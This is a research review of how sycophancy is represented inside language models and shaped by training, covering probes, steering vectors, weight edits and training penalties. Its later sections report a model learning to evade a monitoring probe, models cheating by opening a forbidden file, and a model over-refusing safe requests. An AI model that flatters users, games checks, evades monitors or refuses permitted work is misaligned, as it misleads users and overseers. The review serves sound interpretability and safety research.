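*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* found that the connections between attention heads that matter for sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B also matter for lying, with a correlation above 0.97, which fits a general truth signal. But ordinary truth probes did little better than guessing in one test by Ying and colleagues, where the model agreed with the user in both its honest and its sycophantic replies. That cancels the agreement component *a*, so *t* can't simply be the usual truth direction in their model, although their questions were harder than simple arithmetic such as 18 − 12.

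Even if the simpler explanation is right and a − t does not represent a distinct state, it is still useful to developers because it reduces agreement with false claims while keeping agreement with true ones.

### Facts and opinions

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested whether a direction for giving in on facts also works for opinions, where correctness plays no part. They wrote 3,000 conversations about facts and 3,000 about opinions. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong opinion and the assistant stays neutral. The user then pushes back with one of ten stock phrases, and the model under study writes the next reply.

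GPT-5 labelled each reply as giving in, holding firm or neither. For each dataset, the researchers kept 500 replies that gave in and 500 that held firm, balanced for length, and trained probes on the activation at the end of the reply. The table gives the AUROC on new examples.

| Model and test examples | Probe trained on facts | Probe trained on opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, facts | 0.98 | 0.87 |
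| Gemma-3-12B, opinions | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.61 | 0.92 |

A probe trained on either factual or opinion sycophancy worked nearly as well on the other in Gemma, but lost much of its accuracy in Llama. Gemma's steering vectors for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and either vector changed both kinds of sycophancy by more than 60 percentage points. Llama's vectors had a similarity of −0.11. Its factual sycophancy changed by 22 points with the factual vector and 11 with the opinion vector, while its opinion sycophancy changed by 59 points with the opinion vector and 19 with the factual one.

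The number of directions may therefore depend on the model. But the researchers read these activations after the model had written its reply, and they had cut each reply down to the part that best showed whether the model gave in. If Gemma opens both kinds of concession with similar words, its probes would transfer well for that reason alone. Genadi and colleagues found that another Gemma model tends to give in with stock apologies. Reading the activations before the model replies would avoid this problem.

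Baez and colleagues also steered Llama with both vectors at once, choosing a separate strength for each. The lowest rate of factual sycophancy they could reach without spoiling the replies was 9%, compared with 11% for a single vector built from both datasets. For opinions, the rates were 7% and 14%. Some improvement is almost guaranteed, because with equal numbers of examples from each dataset, the single vector is the average of the two, and a search over two strengths includes that average.

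Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, found something between one direction and several. They placed a Gemma-2 model in 948 situations with social pressure, using system prompts that gave it an agreeable persona motivated by warmth, a wish for approval or fear of conflict. Probes identified the persona from the activations with 100% accuracy, while an automatic judge reading the replies was 57.8% accurate.

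Perfect accuracy means little because the system prompts differ, and a probe may just detect which one the model received. The researchers also tested situations that created the pressure without a persona prompt, and probes were still 96.7% accurate. But the wording of those situations presumably also differs between types, so the probes may be detecting that.

Jain and colleagues found that all three personas shared one dominant direction and differed only in smaller components. When they added the directions for the approval-seeking persona to a neutral run, they recovered 98% of that persona's effect on behaviour, compared with 40% for the conflict-avoiding persona. Removing the directions from a run with the persona changed the output less than 7% as much as wiping out the whole layer did, so the model evidently doesn't depend on these directions even though they can produce the behaviour.

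### One weight matrix in ten of eleven models

In *Belief Without Justification*, a 2026 workshop paper, Noël argues that the mechanism is far more concentrated. Changing a single MLP weight matrix sharply reduced sycophancy in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The method uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix W as a sum of simple parts,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

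with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … . Each part takes whatever the input contains along v, multiplies it by σ and outputs it along u. The largest parts form the dominant subspace. Noël shrank that subspace in one layer, and sycophancy fell steadily, by 31 to 77 percentage points depending on the model. Enlarging it made models sycophantic on otherwise neutral inputs, with a rise of 18 points. The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the edit failed, as Noël had predicted from the sizes of the σ values.

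This result is causal and covers six model families, many more than most studies of activations. Finding the layer requires only the weights, not examples of sycophancy. But the dominant part of a matrix is whichever part amplifies its input most, and it probably serves many purposes. Noël found in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon* that strong compression also changes the model's other abilities, though a mild edit to Gemma-4-E2B reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

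In the test, a model had to choose between given answers after a user stated a belief. It could score better by giving less weight to anything the user says, including true statements. The result covers only one form of sycophancy, so it is consistent with agreement and praise having separate directions. Several signals can pass through the same matrix, and weakening a step they share would affect them all.

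### A failed search for a direction

Aamir and Bin Adil found no usable direction for giving in to pushback in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Llama-3.2-1B. They read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its second answer. Their approach is a good example for other studies because it includes several checks that are often missing.

Some questions make a model cave more than others, so a naive direction could just pick up the subject of the question. The researchers therefore compared activations within a question. The user objected in four different ways, and for each question where the model caved to at least one objection and resisted at least one, they subtracted the average activation for resisting from the average for caving. They then averaged over questions and applied four checks:

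- They held out whole questions, because exchanges about the same question share most of their text.
- They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the analysis, to see what AUROC meaningless labels would give.
- They ran the same procedure on a difference that certainly exists, between prompts with pushback and prompts without it.
- They decided in advance that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70, as well as a clear lead over the shuffled labels.

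| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the examples used to find the direction | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Best AUROC on held-out questions | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| AUROC for the presence of pushback | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Qwen scored barely above the shuffled-label baseline, and Llama did not exceed it. Neither model reached 0.70, so the researchers did not run the steering or ablation experiments they had planned.

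The control for the presence of pushback shows that the code works, but not that it would find a subtle signal, because an extra message from the user is easy to detect. Still, the researchers estimate that even an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.65 would have been distinguishable from the results with shuffled labels. Duszenko and colleagues got similarly weak predictions at the end of the prompt in reasoning models.

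Aamir and Bin Adil always took the most likely next token, so the prompt fully determined whether a model would cave, and the model must contain the relevant information somewhere. Their result shows only that a single direction at the last token doesn't make the outcome easy to read. This leaves open other parts of the model, such as attention heads, which Genadi and colleagues steered more successfully than the residual stream.

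### Testing both sides of a topic

A vector can also predict sycophancy on every test and still have the wrong effect when used to steer a model. Steering that makes a model less likely to agree that the Earth is flat may also make it less likely to agree that the Earth is round. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) checks for this by having the user state each side of a topic in separate conversations.

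The prompt asked Llama-3-8B to act as a friend in a casual conversation and say whether it agreed with statements on 25 topics. On seven of them, such as cats against dogs and tea against coffee, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time, which Buchan counts as sycophantic. Testing only one side of a topic can be misleading. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it usually disagreed with the reverse, so it seems to have had a stable preference for books.

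Buchan made a steering vector by subtracting the model's average activation before agreement from its average activation before disagreement. Steering with this vector reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89% relative to a baseline of 93%. It also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real, but only by 14% relative to a baseline of 96%.

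In terms of the two signals above, Buchan's vector is roughly −a, because it came from comparing agreement with disagreement regardless of truth. It therefore pushes against both kinds of agreement. It has less effect on agreement with facts than with opinions, perhaps because the model has knowledge that supports the facts but little that supports an opinion such as "cats are better than dogs". For each topic, the lower of the model's agreement rates for the two sides predicted how strongly steering would affect the model, with a correlation of 0.88 across the original topics and 0.84 across twelve new ones.

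Sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different regions of activation space. The overlap between their main dimensions was about 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. Yet the steering vector overlapped almost equally with both. The standard vector can therefore fail to capture a distinction that a developer needs, even when the model contains it.

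The side effect also depended on the prompt. With weaker steering, agreement with true statements fell by only 3% in the casual conversation, but it fell from 100% to 70% for the same questions under a neutral prompt. Under that prompt, the model agreed with the sycophantic statements only 5% of the time even without steering, so steering could do little to reduce sycophancy. These results come from one model. In Mistral-7B, the same kind of vector lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of side effects.

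### Graded examples and larger subspaces

A vector built from pairs contains everything that differs between the two sides, including incidental differences in wording. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to filter out these incidental differences by using degrees of sycophancy. A model wrote a neutral reply, rewrote it three times to be more sycophantic, and separately rewrote it three times to be less sycophantic, which gave seven levels.

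The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B, it had 65,536 features. They kept a feature only if its average activity never fell from one level to the next:

level 0 ≤ level 1 ≤ level 2 ≤ level 3,

or did the same in the opposite direction. A feature that is high at level 1 and low at level 2 is unlikely to track sycophancy, even if it happens to differ between the two extremes.

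The filtered features transferred better to new subjects. A classifier based on ordinary pairs distinguished sycophantic, neutral and rejecting replies with 98.3% accuracy on the original type of question and 90.0% to 96.7% on three new types. The best classifier using the filtered features scored at least 98.3% on all four types.

However, the filter isn't strict. Four unrelated averages fall into the right order by chance once in 24 times, so among 65,536 active features, more than 2,500 would pass in each direction by chance. The top levels were also hard to tell apart. On a scale from −10 to 10, a judge gave replies at levels 1, 2 and 3 average scores of 9.7, 9.9 and 9.5. The "neutral" replies averaged 6.0, so even the middle level was fairly sycophantic.

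To test steering, Bohacek and colleagues measured the share of ELEPHANT's signs of social sycophancy that appeared in replies to 50 prompts, so lower scores mean less sycophancy. Their best version scored 0.33, against 0.45 for features from ordinary pairs. But it was the best of ten versions, which scored as high as 0.48, and a simple instruction to the model also scored 0.33.

*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026), by Chen, Feng and colleagues (not the team that found the opinion heads), addresses two other weaknesses of the original method, the difference in answer letters and the reliance on a single direction. Both prompts in each pair state the user's opinion and end with "Answer: (A)". In one, option A is the answer the user favours, and in the other it is the answer the model gives when no one states an opinion. The letter therefore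 can't account for the difference between the prompts.

From 200 such pairs, they used principal component analysis to find the 100 or 150 dimensions along which the differences vary most. They then split each activation, measured from a reference point μ, into a part p inside those dimensions and a remainder r, and scaled the two by different amounts:

h′ = μ + β²p + βr.

Setting β to 1 changes nothing, while setting it to 1.5 multiplies p by 2.25 and r by 1.5. Across three models and three datasets, raising β increased the share of honest answers fairly steadily, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. For contrastive activation addition, the correlation between strength and honesty was −0.12, so stronger steering often made answers less honest.

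This controls sycophancy better, but it is poor evidence that sycophancy has 100 dimensions. Before the analysis, Chen and colleagues subtract the average difference, which is the vector that contrastive activation addition would use, so the remaining dimensions describe how the differences vary from question to question. Scaling also enlarges whatever is already there, without pushing towards honesty or sycophancy. The researchers explain the method by its observed effect, not by a mechanism. The main dimensions are associated with the words "reasoning" and "indeed", but also with fragments of computer code.

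The results also depend heavily on the settings. The correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.18 with a less suitable layer, to 0.09 with a different number of dimensions, and to 0.48 or lower with other exponents. In an early test, the method also worked on free-form replies, but with only 30 examples per setting. Yang and colleagues add a safeguard that would suit all of these methods. They steer on new open-ended prompts, have a judge score both sycophancy and coherence, and discard any setting that makes the text worse.

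### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different comparisons, made at different points in the exchange.

| Study | Comparison | Activations read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vennemeyer and colleagues | Agreement by correctness | End of the reply | Separate directions |
| Baez and colleagues | Giving in or holding firm | End of the reply | Shared in Gemma, mostly separate in Llama |
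| Buchan | Agreeing or disagreeing | Before the reply | One vector affects both kinds of agreement |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | Caving or resisting, within a question | Before the reply | No usable direction |

Token position probably explains the largest gap in accuracy. A probe at the end of a reply can detect what the model has just written, while a probe before the reply has to predict what the model will do. In the study by Vennemeyer and colleagues, the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim, so most of the sycophantic replies must be text that the researchers supplied. Their directions therefore show how a model represents a sycophantic reply once it has been written, which may differ from what leads a model to write one. Even within a reply, small shifts in position matter. In Llama 3.3 70B, the average AUROC was 0.98 at the final token and 0.62 two tokens earlier.

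The choice of examples matters because some forms of sycophancy use different components. In patching experiments, most of the attention heads that most strongly carry a user's stated answer no longer play a major role when the user only asks "Are you sure?". This is stronger evidence for several mechanisms than the geometry of any steering vector. Stated opinions and bare pushback should therefore give different directions, and a dataset that mixes them should give a blend.

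The contrast between Gemma and Llama suggests that models also differ, but size can't fully explain the failed search, because Noël's edit worked in models as small as 1 billion parameters. That edit worked on stated beliefs, however, and changing a matrix can alter behaviour even when no single direction predicts it in advance.

How a direction can be interpreted depends on the control conditions used to find it. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy as a change of answer caused by the user's belief, and builds four versions of each question to isolate that effect. The user's belief is either present or absent, and the answer supplied in the prompt either fits or opposes that belief. The method takes the difference between the two answers when the belief is present and subtracts the same difference when it is absent. This removes the effects of the answer's letter, content and truth, so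 what remains depends on the user having stated the belief. None of the comparisons in the table removes all three at once.

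## How training creates these signals and how it can act on them

Pretraining text is full of arguments, interviews and forum threads, and predicting the next word in them often requires keeping track of who thinks what. A pretrained model could therefore represent a user's opinion without any tendency to adopt it. Post-training might create that tendency or strengthen an existing one.

Models seem to develop the ability to represent the other party before post-training. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, gave models chat logs with four participants and asked who the next message was for. The pretrained versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as the post-trained ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits, including sycophancy, from early pretraining checkpoints. These directions were still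 far from their final orientation but already worked on later versions of the model.

### Whether pretrained models defer to users

Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models repeated a user's views even before preference training. This was surprising because there is no obvious reason why training to predict text would make the assistant in a transcript share the user's opinions. A 2023 forum post, *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*, reported almost no effect on one of the same tests in OpenAI's pretrained models. For example, davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time, where 50% is neutral.

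*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". A model "flipped" if it answered correctly without the cue but chose the cue's letter with it. Across seven kinds of cue, four of the five pretrained models flipped at 0.2% to 4% of the rate of their post-trained versions.

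Only one of the seven cues is a user's opinion. The others include worked examples with wrong answers and a fake earlier answer from the assistant. The rates below are calculated from the published counts for the opinion cue alone. Each rate is the number of flips divided by the number of questions on which the model either flipped or kept the right answer.

| Model | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
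| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 34% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 14% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 7% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25% | 13% |

Qwen is a real exception. Its developers used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. This might explain the result, but Gupta and colleagues couldn't test whether it does.

A model that rarely flips may still represent the cue. To check, the researchers took the questions on which each post-trained model had flipped or resisted, and looked for a direction in the pretrained model's activations that separated the two groups. They repeated this with the cue removed, in case the flipped questions were simply harder. For the user's opinion, excluding Qwen, the AUROC averaged 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it. For five other cues, the average difference between the two conditions was only 0.03. So the pretrained models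 carry a signal about the user's suggestion that partly predicts when their post-trained versions will flip. The signal is weaker than in the post-trained models, whose directions reached an AUROC of 0.83.

### Why tests of pretrained models disagree

The same pretrained models look highly sycophantic on other tests. The table compares three tests of Llama-3.1-8B. For the post-trained model, the first two rows use Meta's own and the third uses Tülu 3, which starts from the same pretrained weights.

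| Study | Pressure on the model | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | User suggests a letter with the question | 0.5% | 34% |
| Sun and colleagues | "Are you sure?" after a right answer | 48% | 72% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rebuttals that name a wrong answer | 59% | 46% |

The scoring rules explain some of the gap. Gupta and colleagues count only switches to the answer letter the user suggested, while the other two studies count any change from right to wrong. A pretrained model that answers anew each time will change many answers for reasons unrelated to the user. Neither score subtracts the changes that a neutral follow-up would cause.

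Prompt format probably matters too. Gupta and colleagues gave the pretrained models the prompts they had written for the post-trained ones, and the pretrained models often handled them badly. For the opinion cue, Mistral's pretrained version yielded only 225 usable questions, compared with 2,217 for the post-trained version. In Yang and colleagues' test, the pretrained model reads a plain transcript in which the user's objection is followed by the label "Revised Answer:". A different answer usually follows that label, so a good text predictor should change its answer even if it has no tendency to please anyone. Gupta and colleagues' test may therefore understate deference in pretrained models, while Yang and colleagues' test probably overstates it.

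Smaller changes in wording seem to matter less. In the forum post, ending the prompt with "I believe the best answer is" raised davinci's agreement to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%. Yang and colleagues ran the Perez questions on three newer pretrained models and got about 72% for each, so pretraining data may also affect the result.

The evidence on model size is limited. Perez and colleagues found more sycophancy in larger models, but the forum post reported no such trend in OpenAI's pretrained models. In Sun and colleagues' "Are you sure?" test, the pretrained Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters abandoned 2% of its right answers, and the one with 9 billion abandoned 58%. Google's post-trained versions abandoned about 75% at both sizes. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the smaller pretrained model may have handled the dialogue format differently.

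### Instruction tuning or preference training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, followed by preference training on judgements about pairs of replies. Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, because people tend to rate agreeable replies highly.

Yang and colleagues tested that explanation on three small models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage. The scores are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

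| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals (SycEval) | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions (Perez) | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
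| Social (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers. The pretrained column is the least reliable, partly because only 15% to 48% of the pretrained models' ELEPHANT replies were coherent.

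The ELEPHANT averages also don't distinguish between accepting a user's premises and validating their feelings. The pretrained models already accepted the premise in most of their coherent replies, while validation rose mainly during SFT. On open-ended requests for advice, the pretrained models validated the user's feelings in 37–47% of their coherent replies. This rose to 65–84% after SFT, compared with 19% of human replies.

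In OLMo 3, preference training then raised validation from 74% to 88% on the Reddit posts whose writers were in the wrong, but lowered acceptance of the writer's framing from 88% to 71%. The model became warmer and also more likely to question the writer's account. The average in the table includes the change in validation but not the change in acceptance of framing.

Two other studies point to SFT. Gupta and colleagues found that OLMo 2's flip rate across their cues rose from 5.3% to 57.7% during SFT. Sun and colleagues trained the pretrained Gemma-2-2B on about 10,000 ordinary example conversations, and the share of right answers the model abandoned when asked "Are you sure?" rose from 2% to 63%. Preference training then lowered that share to 56%.

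### Sycophancy from neutral preference data

Preference training can still be the main cause of a particular kind of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 gave in when a user objected to its answer. The rate more than doubled during preference training and stayed high afterwards.

OLMo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to increase the margin

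m = log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)],

where π is the probability the model gives a reply and π₀ is the probability it gave that reply before this stage. The margin depends only on how the two replies differ. In most of OLMo 3's pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen reply and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected one. This technique is called delta learning. Training on these pairs alone produced even more sycophancy than the full dataset, while training on the remaining pairs, which GPT had judged, reproduced less than half of the effect.

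*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model flagged under 1% of the training examples as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected replies than chosen ones. But of the two Qwen models that wrote the replies, the large one is more than ten times as sycophantic as the tiny one. The leading hypothesis is that OLMo 3 learns the general difference between the two models, including how readily each gives in, from text on unrelated subjects.

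This seems to contradict the small change at the same stage in Yang and colleagues' table, where OLMo 3's score for rebuttals rose only from 60.5 to 63.8. But the tests apply different kinds of pressure. In the delta-learning work, the user makes a bare demand such as "That's incorrect. Acknowledge the mistake." In SycEval, the user names a wrong answer and often supports it with invented arguments or citations. A training stage could make a model much more likely to give in to one kind of pressure while barely changing its response to the other, especially since responses to opinions and to bare pushback rely on partly different attention heads.

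The delta-learning result also weakens Yang and colleagues' conclusion that exposure to sycophancy was probably greatest during SFT. They projected samples of each stage's training data onto a sycophancy direction. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example, but SFT had 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for every model came from SFT. But if nearly neutral pairs can double a model's sycophancy, a dataset's average projection is a poor measure of how much sycophancy a model learns from it. The highest-scoring datasets were also full of named characters and words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly measure a cheerful style.

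The cause is also hard to identify because other language models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote much of the SFT data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences could therefore enter a new model through the example replies it is trained on.

### What post-training changes inside the model

Sun and colleagues propose that post-training connects sycophancy to a representation the model already has. They borrow the literary theorist Mikhail Bakhtin's term "addressivity", which means being directed at someone. A pretrained model continues a text, whereas an assistant speaks to a person whose instructions it has learned to follow.

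They looked for addressivity using pairs of prompts with the same content:

- a model's own chat template or an unfamiliar one;
- "Respond to what the user says" or "Continue the following text";
- "I think the answer is B" or "My friend thinks the answer is B".

For each contrast, they used a sparse autoencoder to find the feature whose average activity differed most between the two versions. To check that these features were involved in recognising an addressee, they altered the model's weights so that no component could write along a feature's direction. Both pretrained and post-trained models usually became worse at working out who a message in the four-person chats was for.

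Steering significantly changed sycophancy in the expected direction in 58 of 60 comparisons for the post-trained Gemma and 54 of 60 for the post-trained Llama, compared with 0 of 32 and 4 of 32 for their pretrained versions. Steering Gemma towards the conversational context raised the share of right answers it abandoned after "Are you sure?" from 75% to 85%, and steering it the other way lowered the share to 74%. Social sycophancy changed more. Gemma's rate of validation on the Reddit posts was 50 points above the human rate without steering, and 81 or 41 points above it with steering, depending on the direction.

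The contrast is less clean than it appears from the counts, because the researchers chose a separate steering strength for each model and feature. For the conversational context, they added the direction to the post-trained Gemma at ten times the strength they used in the pretrained one. To partly address this, they also steered both versions along the same direction, taken from the pretrained model, and measured how much the sycophantic answer's logit rose relative to the other answer's. On the Reddit posts, it rose by 1.74 in the post-trained Gemma and by almost nothing in the pretrained one. In Llama, the increases were 1.28 in the post-trained version and 0.10 in the pretrained one.

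The researchers then tested whether this kind of sycophancy is tied to the word "user". They trained two pretrained Gemma models on conversations in which the role tag was "John", then replaced the tag with five other names. The models were about as sycophantic towards the new names as towards John. Sun and colleagues conclude that the sycophancy depends on the presence of an addressee. The experiment rules out a strong dependence on one name, but every test condition had an addressee, so it can't show what happens without one.

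The user model described in earlier sections includes a user's opinion and education, which indicate what that person might welcome. Addressivity could determine whether this information affects the answer at all. Nobody has yet tested this, for example by weakening an addressivity direction and checking whether the opinion heads lose their effect.

### Penalising a sycophancy score

If a model contains a readable signal for sycophancy, developers could use it in training. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, added such a signal to a reward model. They trained a linear probe on the reward model's activations to separate sycophantic replies from others, then replaced the reward R with

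R̂ = R − λS,

where S is the probe's score, positive for sycophantic replies and negative for others. They set λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward, on average, across different replies to the same prompt. If rewards typically vary by 2 points and probe scores by 3, then λ = 0.75 × 2 / 3 = 0.5. A flattering reply with a reward of 6 and a score of 4 gets 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. A franker reply with a reward of 5 and a score of −2 gets 5 + 1 = 6, and wins.

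For each of 300 poems, a model wrote feedback for a user who claimed to like the poem, one who claimed to dislike it and one who gave no opinion. The researchers measured sycophancy as the share of poems for which the user who claimed to like the poem got more positive feedback than the neutral user, minus the share for which the user who claimed to dislike it did. They generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the ones chosen by the ordinary reward became more sycophantic, while those chosen by the penalised reward became less so.

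The experiment shows that the probe can identify less sycophantic feedback on poems, but it doesn't show what a model would learn from training on this reward, because choosing among finished replies doesn't change the model's weights. Papadatos and Freedman also warn that probes can be brittle.

### Adding the trait during training

Trait directions like those traced through pretraining are called persona vectors, which researchers introduced in 2025. Developers can use them for preventative steering, in which they add the sycophancy vector to the model's activations during training and stop adding it afterwards. Counterintuitively, the resulting model is less sycophantic than it would have been without the steering.

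A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the training data is easiest to fit when the activations have a component of T = 3 along the trait's direction. Let c be the part of that component that comes from the weights, and α the part that comes from steering. Training pushes the total towards T:

c + α = T, so c = T − α.

Without steering, the weights learn c = 3 and the trait stays in the model. With α = 3, steering already supplies as much of the trait as fitting the data requires, so training leaves c at 0 and the trait is absent when steering stops. Steering too strongly would overshoot, with α = 5 giving c = −2.

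Steering a finished model against sycophancy, by contrast, leaves the learned trait in the weights and has to be applied during every reply. But the arithmetic depends on the assumption that a constant vector can stand in for what the model learns from the data. A constant vector may be a poor match for a tendency that appears only in some conversations, such as giving in when a user pushes back without giving a reason.

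### Penalising reliance on sycophancy

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested preventative steering and several alternatives on OLMo 3's preference training. Their own method distinguishes how strongly a concept appears in a model's activations or output (expression) from how much a decision depends on it (reliance). A model might need to detect that a reply flatters the user, but the flattery shouldn't make it more likely to choose that reply.

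Let z be the activation at a chosen layer, v the sycophancy direction with length 1, and s the preference margin that DPO increases. The method measures reliance as

ν = (∇s · v)(z · v).

The first factor is how much the margin changes per unit of movement along v, and the second is how far the activation extends along v. If the margin rises by 0.5 per unit and the activation extends 4 units, then ν = 2. Training minimises

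loss = DPO loss + λ × average of ν²,

so this example would add 4λ to the average. The researchers took v from the checkpoint before preference training, as a difference in means.

With the reliance penalty, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gained nearly as much benchmark performance from preference training as it usually does, while its sycophancy stayed close to its level before that training. The penalty also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering had some success. Removing the 30,000 pairs that most activated the probe barely reduced sycophancy, and penalising the rewards of individual replies did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less of everything. This is what one would expect if the sycophancy comes from the overall difference between two authors rather than from identifiable replies.

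The behavioural test measures only how often the model gives in to objections, so a model that simply became stubborn, as Llama-2 did when steered towards "uneducated", would also score well.

### Whether a model learns to evade the probe

A well-known objection to any training that rewards a low probe reading is that the model may learn to produce that reading while still telling users what they want to hear. A probe is useful because it reads something the model computes for other reasons. If the model learns to change that computation just to lower the reading, the probe will no longer detect the behaviour.

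The risk depends on how the score enters training. In reinforcement learning, a high score can make a reply less likely in future. But if the training signal also passes through the probe into the activations, the model can lower the score of the same reply by representing it differently. Fel and colleagues compared both setups on a number puzzle where the model could cheat by opening a forbidden file, and on harmful requests. The table gives balanced accuracy for cheating and AUROC for harmful answers.

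| Probe performance | Cheating | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe, before training | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Original probe, when training passed through it | 0.57 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Original probe, when it only affected the reward | 0.87–0.90 | 0.84–0.86 |
| New probe, when training had passed through the old one | 0.97–0.98 | 0.84–0.86 |

The second row supports the objection. In a longer run on harmful requests, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. The last row shows that the problem is limited, because a new linear probe could still find the information.

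The behaviour improved even when the original probe failed. Ordinary training led the model to cheat on every puzzle. With each of the probe-based methods, it almost never cheated and solved at least 96% of the puzzles honestly. When training passed through the probe, one model's harmfulness score fell from 0.70 to 0.16. A model can therefore change how it represents a behaviour and also engage in it less, which the objection as usually stated leaves out.

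Keeping the original probe accurate doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Fel and colleagues got the lowest harmfulness scores by rewarding replies according to a frozen copy of the model, whose activations training couldn't change. But the trained model refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, and with longer training it began producing repeated refusals and long moralising passages. Papadatos and Freedman's method could have a similar problem if used for full training, since a model might learn to please users in ways their probe doesn't detect.

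The results for sycophancy itself are encouraging. During OLMo 3's training with the reliance penalty, the original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a new linear probe remained perfect throughout. But a new probe needs labelled examples, so it can confirm only that the kind of sycophancy in those examples is still readable. If the model had started to flatter people more instead of giving in, the probe and the behavioural test might both have failed to detect it. Agreement and praise have largely separate directions in the models that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied, so a penalty on one could easily miss the other.

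This was probably also a favourable case for the reliance penalty, because the pressure to bring a penalised concept back depends on how much it helps with the training task. In Fel and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, a model penalised for using the background along one fixed direction began to represent it along another, because the background still helped to predict the label. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps tracked this change and raised accuracy on the hardest images from about 85% to 95%. In OLMo 3's preference data, the sycophancy direction was almost unrelated to the average difference between chosen and rejected replies, with a cosine similarity below 0.1, so encoding sycophancy elsewhere would have helped little with training. Ratings from users who enjoy being agreed with would create much stronger pressure, and the reliance penalty has not yet been tested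 with such ratings.

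## Whether what pleases the user can be separated from what serves the user

Users give high ratings to both good help and flattery. A developer who wants to train on the help alone needs two signals inside the model, one for the user's approval and one for the user's interests, and has to be able to read or change either without the other.

### Three definitions of the user's interests

A reply could serve someone by giving them accurate beliefs, by leading to better outcomes later, or by being what they would endorse if fully informed. For the retired engineer who wants to invest in her friend's restaurant, a warning that the lease is about to run out probably serves her in all three ways. It corrects her beliefs about the business, it may save her money, and she would be glad of it once she understood the consequences.

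The definitions can also conflict. If the model hides the problem and the landlord happens to renew the lease, she has a false belief but a good outcome. If she would happily lose the money to keep her friend in business, she wouldn't endorse advice that considers only her savings. A patient about to have an operation may prefer not to hear the survival odds, in which case the patient wouldn't endorse the most accurate answer.

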